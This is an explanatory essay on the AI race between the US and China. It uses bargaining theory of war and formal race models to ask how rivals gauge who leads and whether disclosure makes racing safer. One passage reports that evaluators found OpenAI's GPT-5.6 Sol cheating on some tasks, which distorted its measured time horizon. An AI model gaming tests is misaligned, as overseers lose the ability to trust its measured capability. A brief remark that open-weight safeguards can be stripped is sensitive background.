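# How AI rivals learn who is ahead: racing, disclosure and verifiable agreements

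## Why would rivals race when a deal could leave both better off?

The governments of the United States and China are competing, along with several companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Chatham House, a policy institute in London, places the two countries far ahead of the rest of the world. It reports $110 billion of private AI investment in the United States and, for 2025, an expected $98 billion in China, though the two figures may not count the same things. The leading American companies include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which train the models, and Nvidia, which supplies the chips. All six signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Both countries fear losing the race to superintelligence, a system that outdoes people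 at nearly every kind of mental work.

Each rival knows its own systems better than the others do, and none can easily commit itself to future actions. So they learn who leads largely by racing, releasing models and spying. All of these are expensive, and some are dangerous. Agreements to test, disclose or pause under inspection might let them learn this more cheaply.

"Ahead" can mean several things. The simplest measure is who has the best model, although a company may not have released its best one. Another is computing power, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a company or country commands. A third is speed of research, which depends on how much of that computing power goes into research and how much today's models help to build tomorrow's. For an army, the measure is use, and a country whose best model trails may still put AI into weapons and intelligence work sooner.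 *Winning the AI Race*, the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, treats all this as one contest. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls that premise misleading, because the United States and China are not on the same path to AI leadership. The models of racing below reduce all these measures to one number, a side's chance of winning, so they fit best where the contest has one finish line.

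Racing has drawbacks even for the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would shorten the time for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), draw money away from safety research and promote secrecy. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the companies' joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent is a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, though, the companies race even though doing so leaves them worse off by their own reckoning.

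### The bargain that fighting wastes

Political scientists know this puzzle from the study of war. War harms both sides, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents them from reaching one.

Suppose two sides, A and B, both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, the range runs from A's chance of winning minus the damage to A, up to A's chance of winning plus the damage to B. Its width is the sum of the damage to both sides, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

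Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. The second is that neither side prefers an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half of the prize. The third is that the prize can be divided. He thinks none of these is especially strong, at least for the disputes over territory and influence he has in mind.

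An inclination to fight, greed, rivalry and the absence of a world government therefore explain little by themselves, since even a greedy state would rather have 0.6 without a war than with one. An explanation has to show what keeps the two sides from reaching the range or staying in it.

### When each side knows only its own strength

Suppose A knows its chance of winning is 0.8, but B believes it is 0.4. Fighting is worth 0.7 to A, so A will accept no less. B expects 0.5 from a fight, so it offers A at most 0.5, and they can't agree on a split. At the true odds, however, a fight is worth only 0.1 to B, and any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave both better off than fighting.

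The gap comes from private information, which is what one side knows about its own capability or intentions and the other side does not. Fearon adds that a rational B should distrust its own estimate, because B knows that A has information B lacks. If the two shared what they knew, they would agree on the odds and see the bargain, so we still need to explain why they don't share it.

B might knowingly risk a fight because a low offer can be worth more on average. Suppose B thinks there are two chances in three that A is weak and would win with probability 0.2, and one in three that A is strong and would win with probability 0.8. These average to B's estimate of 0.4. A weak A would settle for 0.1 and a strong one for 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 two times in three and otherwise gets a fight worth 0.1 to it, for an average of about 0.63. So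 B makes the low offer and accepts one chance in three of a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

A strong A can't convince B simply by announcing that it is strong. If B raised its offer to 0.7 for anyone who said so, a weak A would say so too and gain 0.6, so B learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves more generally that when a statement doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff, the listener makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. (The proof sets aside cases in which the listener picks its demands at random.) His example is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

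Rivals may have reason to hide their strength as well as exaggerate it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they conceded very little in negotiation. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Sharing this information might have won concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

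A side can persuade its rival with a costly signal, an act it would not find worthwhile if it were bluffing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved empty. Such signals bring dangers. Mobilisation is convincing because it makes war more likely, which a resolute state fears less than a bluffing one does. In the extreme case, a rising state may start a war to prove that it is stronger than others think. Costly revelation means learning relative strength from such expensive or dangerous acts because nobody believes mere claims.

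### When the balance is about to shift

A deal can fail even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1, and both sides know that A's chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.6 now to 0.1 in the second period. A fight now settles both periods and gives A 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Under peace, the most B can hand over in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B is stronger and sets the terms, so it leaves A only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A therefore fights now, because peace gives it at most 1.

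Fighting now is worth 0.7 to B, so a division that gave A 0.6 in each period, 1.2 in all, would leave both better off than war. A turns it down because B will have an incentive to take back A's share once B is strong, and nobody can stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

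The example depends on Fearon's assumption that B dictates the terms in the second period. Powell sets a harder test by asking how much B could credibly promise A at most. B could win 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting in the second period, so a promise to leave A the remaining 0.2 is believable. Peace might then give A 1.2, which is better than the 1.1 from fighting now, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 no longer forces a war. A fall from 0.7 to 0.1 still does, because fighting now would give A 1.3. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by force. On this account, peace can survive a slow decline because the rising side can compensate the declining side along the way.

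### Racing in place of fighting

Most of this also applies to racing. A's chance of winning the fight becomes its chance of being first to build a system that settles the contest. The losses from fighting become the money spent, the safety work neglected and the risk that someone loses control of what they have built. A bargain would be an agreement to slow down, pause or share the gains.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a government accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses completely. Suppose the winner takes a prize worth 1 and a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing. A race that A would win with probability 0.6 is then worth 0.51 to A and 0.34 to B. A safe deal that gave A between 0.51 and 0.66 of the prize, and B the rest, would be better for both.

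The harm from a race falls differently from the harm of a war, though, because a loss of control threatens the developer and its rival alike. A side that stops alone still faces the danger the other creates. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule for everyone would bring.

Private information is common among AI companies. A company whose unreleased model is far better than its released ones is like A at 0.8, facing a rival who judges by the released models and believes 0.4. Outsiders can learn something about a company's data centres, but it is much harder for them to tell how it divides its computing power between customers and research, or how good its unreleased model is. The company may exaggerate its progress to impress investors or discourage a competitor. It may also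 keep quiet, because a rival who knew the truth might speed up, steal the model or, in the case of states, attack the programme. To prove its strength, it would have to release the model or reveal how it works, much as Japan would have had to reveal its war plan.

Rivals also race when they overestimate each other. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project during the Second World War, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). If racing also promotes secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts, a race adds to the ignorance that helped start it.

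The commitment problem may be worse in AI than in the wars Fearon analyzed. Suppose A is slightly ahead but expects B to overtake it, and B proposes that A hold back now in return for a fair share of the gains later. If B's lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that B could impose its will on all other states and keep that power, no court or coalition could make B share the gains as promised. So A does better to keep racing while its chance of winning is still 0.6.

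Capability research in Gan's scenario speeds up as the models improve. At full speed, the first half of his capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A competitor three months behind on the same path would therefore be only halfway up the scale when the leader finished. The scale is made up and the calibration is illustrative, but they show how a modest lead in time could become the kind of sudden shift in the balance between rivals that Powell's argument requires.

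The US government could impose a common rule on American companies and punish those that broke it, but no higher authority could do the same to the US and Chinese governments.

### Is there a pie to divide?

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that Fearon's framework fits such races, because the reward for winning may be so large and sudden that it makes little sense to describe the outcome as dividing a prize. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". They also note that the danger in a technology race comes from how the states run it, which they control far better than the outbreak of a war. Their model therefore leaves out the division and has each state trade off safety against speed.

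They are right that the range from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't apply to a prize of that kind, since nobody will sign a treaty that gives A six tenths of a superintelligence. But the puzzle remains, because Powell shows that even when a prize can't be divided, there are bargains that both sides prefer to a fight. A and B could draw lots, with A winning six times in ten. That is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while fighting for the same odds is worth 0.5 and 0.3. Powell compares this to two firms that choose binding arbitration to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. The scheme works only if the loser abides by the result, and nothing forces a state to do so. An indivisible prize therefore creates a commitment problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a race to produce "rapid, discontinuous power shifts", which are the condition under which deals break down in Powell's account.

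Some bargains leave the prize alone. Under Gan's common rule, the companies all slow down together, which reduces the hazard without changing anyone's odds of winning. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by leaving it. When the rewards of supremacy are high, however, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides. The objection therefore still partly applies to the largest prizes, because although a deal that both sides would prefer exists in principle, fewer such deals hold up without an enforcer.

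### Telling the two problems apart

One test of which problem is at work is whether the deal would still fail if each side could read all of the other's files. In the example where A knows 0.8 and B believes 0.4, B would read the files, correct its estimate and find the splits between 0.7 and 0.9. In the example where A's chance collapses in the second period, A would learn nothing new from the files and would fight anyway.

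*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that verification, or checking that the other party keeps an agreement, does not change the payoffs, so each side would still break the deal if the other did. Verification can be enough when each side prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, because then only doubt about the rival would push either side to race. If one side would gain by breaking a deal that its rival keeps, inspectors can report the breach, but the report helps only if the rival still has time to respond.

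In practice the two problems often occur together. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games by Fearon and Powell to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to override its rival's sovereignty, and the rival cannot hold it to a promise. The paper concedes that the original games lack some characteristic features of competition over AI. Fearon's reason for separating the problems still applies, because in his account of preventive war the states fail to settle even though they understand each other's motives perfectly.

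Powell also cites evidence from real wars. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually have an accurate picture of each other's strength and resolve, yet many such wars continue, which ignorance cannot easily explain. Better information can even make conflict more likely. As Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, it became less willing to meet his demands.

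## How do AI rivals find out who is ahead today, and at what cost?

The easiest way to judge a rival is to try the models it has released. Anyone can pay OpenAI or Anthropic to use a closed model, which stays on its maker's servers, and test it on the same tasks as a competitor's model. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately. Companies advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

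AI developers choose which of their scores to publish. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, its published scores put V4 level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 on nine benchmarks it had fixed in advance and found it about eight months behind. On three public mathematics contests, V4 came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A private test is harder to prepare for because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. In its technical paper, DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

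A release can also cause more alarm than it justifies. In January 2025 a DeepSeek model that rivalled the best American ones cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

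For a week after the announcement, the main evidence of K3's strength was a list of scores that Moonshot selected. British and American government testers then published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so on 20. The testers looked only at cyberattacks, so K3 may still have matched American models at other work.

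A company that proves its strength by publishing a model's weights also makes that strength available to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can strip out the safeguards and the maker can't recall the copies. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

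### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times V4's. To express the lag in months, CAISI looks for the date when the best American model was at V4's level. That model was GPT-5, released eight months before V4.

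The conversion is imprecise. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index and gives an error range for each model. Its range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, is 148 to 159, with a best estimate just under 152. American models had passed the bottom of that range by August 2025, and the top is just below the best estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month as K2.6. Taken literally, the range means K2.6 could have been anywhere from eight months behind to almost level. The uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller, because some errors in such an index shift every model's score in the same direction.

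Small changes to the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of another Chinese open-weight model, found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that the maker recommended. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. On one day in September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The lower one came from standard software that the foundation uses to compare all models, and the higher one from software that let Astra use memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A rival needs the lower score to compare Astra with another model and the higher one to learn what OpenAI can do with its own tools.

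METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. A tester can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. When a model cheats often, this choice affects the estimate more than the model's other answers do.

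Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models' programming in a bare set-up rather than in the software in which they are trained and used. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests to them.

Testing is cheap, but getting access can be hard. One full run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and just over a dollar with V4. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 and ran them on its own servers. To measure the full capabilities of the closed American models, it needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. So the US government can examine the best Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, while a Chinese tester can use American models only in the form their makers choose to sell.

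### How far behind is China?

In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump said that the United States was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. He concluded, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Measured estimates are mostly lower. The newest, from October and November 2026, still disagree. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports a lag of up to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also has a new figure for cyber tasks.

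| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | The two countries, on no stated measure | 12 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the best American ones since 2023, general index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the best American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
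| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from comparing different things. The gap between open-weight and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, since Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. An average since 2023 includes a time when China was much further behind. Results also vary by field. CAISI dated GLM-5.2's overall ability to December 2025 and its cyber ability to February 2026. Within cyber, results vary by task. AISI found V4 comparable on short tasks to a model five months older, but in the long simulated attack V4 did worse than a model seven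 months older that had not been among the best.

The percentage-point gap between two models' scores doesn't measure how many months one is behind the other. When both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores differ by only a few points however long the lag, as V4's mathematics results show.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and added that every month counted. He was arguing for speed, which a narrow lead made more urgent. Trump's claim of a wide lead supported his argument against sharing. Because each man had a reason to give his figure whether or not it was true, a Chinese official who wanted to know the actual gap would have learned little from either.

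### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so public rankings probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this, but that figure is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

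Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it in November. The public sees a gap of six months, but the true gap is nine. If the American company had spent three more months testing its model before release, the public gap would have been three months, and commentators would have reported that China was catching up, even though the true gap was still nine months.

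A model that a company never releases may not be ranked. Epoch AI's list marks a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. Such models matter to the race because companies use their best systems to help build the next ones. CFR gives this as a reason why the American lead may be growing. A test that both sides trusted could cover unreleased models, which public rankings can't score until they are released.

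### Counting chips

Rivals can also compare computing power, since a company with more of it can train larger models and run more experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. These estimates cost little to make and reveal no method that a rival could copy. For now, rivals have to make them from outside the data centers, though treaty inspectors might one day be able to count the chips inside.

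Computing power is a poor guide to who has the better model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is roughly half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another's, and estimates that this shortens China's lag by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind that estimate useful but scarce. It doubts that the difference arises because Chinese companies get more out of each chip, as some people argue, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more efficiency gains, but counting chips can't settle the question.

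Other inputs are easier to misread. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian disagrees with those who take this as a sign that China will win, because industry uses almost two thirds of that electricity and China is short of advanced chips, which electricity can't replace. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

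### Spies, staff and copies

A spy or a former employee may know what outsiders can't test, such as how good a rival's unreleased model is. The public knows least about this channel. If a spy steals the model, the theft closes the gap that the spying was meant to measure, and the victim will tighten its security if it finds out.

People who change jobs carry knowledge legally. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, both returned from the United States. But Qian cites research showing that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. News of American research therefore probably reaches China this way less often than the famous cases suggest. This news also goes out of date. When the gap is about seven months, someone who left a company a year ago knows mainly about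 models that everyone has since been able to try.

The surest way for a company to learn whether it can match a rival's model is to train one itself. This takes a full training run, though a follower pays less than the leader did, an advantage ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist saving effort by riding behind another. The follower can copy techniques the leader has already proved, buy the same training material for less a few months later, and train its model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk reports that an Alibaba campaign put 151 million exchanges through American models in September 2026. Anthropic says that distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept Chinese companies close behind, but it competes with them and so has an interest in that explanation.

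A follower that matches the leader in this way learns that it can reach the level of the leader's last release, but not how far the leader has moved on since or how well the follower would do alone. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

Copying is the greatest harm that a public release does to the leader. If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, American companies lose about half of the lead that their chips would otherwise give them. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Programming ability is hard to protect in any case, because customers have to see the code and can run it to check that it works.

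### When does it pay to show strength?

Armies have long had to choose between revealing what they can do and hiding it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long study military capabilities that work only while they stay secret. A state must reveal such a capability to win concessions with it, but its rival may then find a countermeasure. Green and Long think states in a long peacetime competition often have reason to reveal, because the political gain comes now and the military loss comes only if there is a war, whereas earlier scholars mostly concluded that states would keep these capabilities secret. They expect a state to reveal a capability when it doubts that the rival could counter it and when it could duplicate the capability, so that losing one version would not leave it with nothing.

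Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. As Western tracking improved, the Soviet Union kept its submarines closer to home, where its ships and aircraft could protect them. Both governments had to reconsider from time to time what to show and what to hide.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a mostly friendly critique, points out that a state can show what it can do while keeping the technical details secret. AI companies do much the same when they publish scores but hide their methods. The theory explains this fairly well. A new training method is easy to copy, and its owner may have no substitute for it, whereas a rival can learn from a score what is possible but not how to achieve it. It also makes sense that trailing companies give away their weights, because the leaders would gain little from copying them.

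Cyberattack is a harder case for the theory. A model that can find unknown flaws in software loses much of its value as a weapon once defenders repair the flaws, so a state that planned to use one should keep it secret. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs, and AISI notes that two such models in April 2026 prompted international warnings to act. Companies have reason to announce these models because they sell to the people who need defending and want to impress customers and investors. Green and Long's argument therefore applies better to governments than to companies, and a government might well have a strong model that no ranking lists.

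Rivals also use the information differently in AI. A rival that learns about a new submarine detector usually responds by building a quieter submarine, which reduces the leader's advantage in one kind of fight. When the advance is a new AI model, the rival usually copies it and so moves forward in the race itself. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, raised the spread of technology as a risk in their exchange with Green and Long, and it may be the main risk in AI.

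Displays can mislead as well. Holmes recalls that Soviet designers piled missiles and antennae in plain view on the decks of their warships, while American designers hid better missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked stronger but were probably weaker. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may reveal a weapon to make its rival spend money on defences against something it only half understands. Secrecy can also keep the owner from learning how well a weapon works. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail in use, and an AI model that only its makers have tried may surprise them too.

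### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States was also wrong for about four years about who led in long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence could see few of those factories or launch sites. In 1958 its estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. Politicians called this the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

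President Eisenhower had reason to doubt it. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign of large numbers of missiles. But they had photographed only part of the country, so the pictures couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere. He also couldn't publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. In May 1960 Soviet air defences shot one of the planes down. The flights over the Soviet Union ended, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

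That August, the first film capsule to return from the Corona satellite programme covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower still. The gap favoured the United States. In October, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, told the public that American forces were superior without mentioning satellites, much as Holmes would advise.

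By the time the photographs showed that Khrushchev had been bluffing, the United States had already expanded its own missile programmes. The photographs could settle the question because large missiles of that period needed launch sites visible from orbit. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

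## Does knowing who is ahead make a race safer?

The missile gap suggests that accurate information makes a race safer, since the United States had rushed to catch up with a rival that was behind it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) still cites this work on the danger of knowing too much about a rival's progress.

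### When the better score always wins

Each team in the model has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner receives 1 if its AI works, and everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. When a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. A team with η = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with η = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

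Suppose A and B both know that A's capability is 0.3 higher, and enmity is total (η = 1). If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could overtake it with any level below 0.2. B's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but B would take the chance because it gets nothing from A's success. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. B could now win only by dropping every precaution, and it would gain nothing from an AI that was certain to cause a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams know they are level, both choose a safety level of 0.

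On this logic, a lead in months means little until we compare it with the time full precautions would take. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. A leader seven months ahead of a bitter rival could take full precautions if they required five months, but only about seven tenths of them if they required ten.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety most, because stronger ones expect to win anyway. The winner of a two-team race is then reckless only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner can be reckless even if both teams are strong, as long as they are similar in capability. A larger field makes this worse, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the two in a two-team race.

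If neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, each expects to win half the time. With μ = 2, a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so it would win safely slightly less than half the time and would have no reason to cut. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the state of AI research at the time, when teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

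Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Range of capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, η = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 10, η = 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| μ = 0.5, η = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The range of capabilities is so narrow that every team is weak by the model's standard, and even the strongest takes only a third of the possible precautions if it knows nothing about its rival. A team that knows it leads by 0.25 can take half of them. So disclosure makes some races safer, even in the model that made it look dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both capability and enmity matter little, and keeping it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make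 it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Adding luck

In that model the side with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this assumption is too strong, because luck matters in research. They call the score performance, k = x − s, where x is capability and s is safety. If d is A's performance minus B's, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where e is about 2.718. The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, A wins 60 per cent of the time at m = 2 and 98 per cent of the time at m = 20.

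Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Much of today's AI development looks like the second case, though they admit that decisiveness is hard to measure.

The more decisive a performance lead is (the higher m is), the more a rival gains by cutting safety. Suppose A and B are equally capable, enmity is total and both take every precaution. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If A cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8, it gains a performance lead of 0.2. At m = 2, this gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works 80 per cent of the time. That is worth 0.48, slightly less than staying safe. At m = 20, the same cut is worth 0.79. B has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both have a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of a disaster is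 90 per cent.

Each side can then expect only 0.05, a tenth of what each would get from full safety. Each knows the other's strength, but they still race because neither can make the other keep to the safer course, so they have a commitment problem even after solving the information problem.

Now suppose both know that A's capability is higher by 1, again with m = 20 and total enmity. In the model, A then chooses a safety level of about 0.91 and wins about 19 times in 20, and the chance of a disaster falls to about 14 per cent. Public information therefore makes a race safer when the gap is wide, but more dangerous when it is narrow.

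Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger across all possible pairs of rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the risk for capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public capability is riskier than private capability when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning. As in the older model, races in which states don't know even their own capability are never riskier than races in which each state knows its own.

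Luck affects safety most when rivals know they are close in capability. If A and B are equal and enmity is total, more luck raises their safety from 0.1 at m = 20 to 0.33 at m = 6 and 1 at m = 2, because cutting corners no longer makes a win likely. When each state knows only its own capability, the winner is usually well ahead of the loser, so a little more luck has less effect. States that fear they are weak also keep taking risks, because they don't know when their rival is weak too.

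### What the laggard does

A wide gap lets the leader be more careful, but it may not have the same effect on the laggard. In the example where A is ahead by 1, B keeps a safety level of only about 0.05 because it gains nothing if A succeeds. The race is fairly safe only because B rarely wins and, in the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster.

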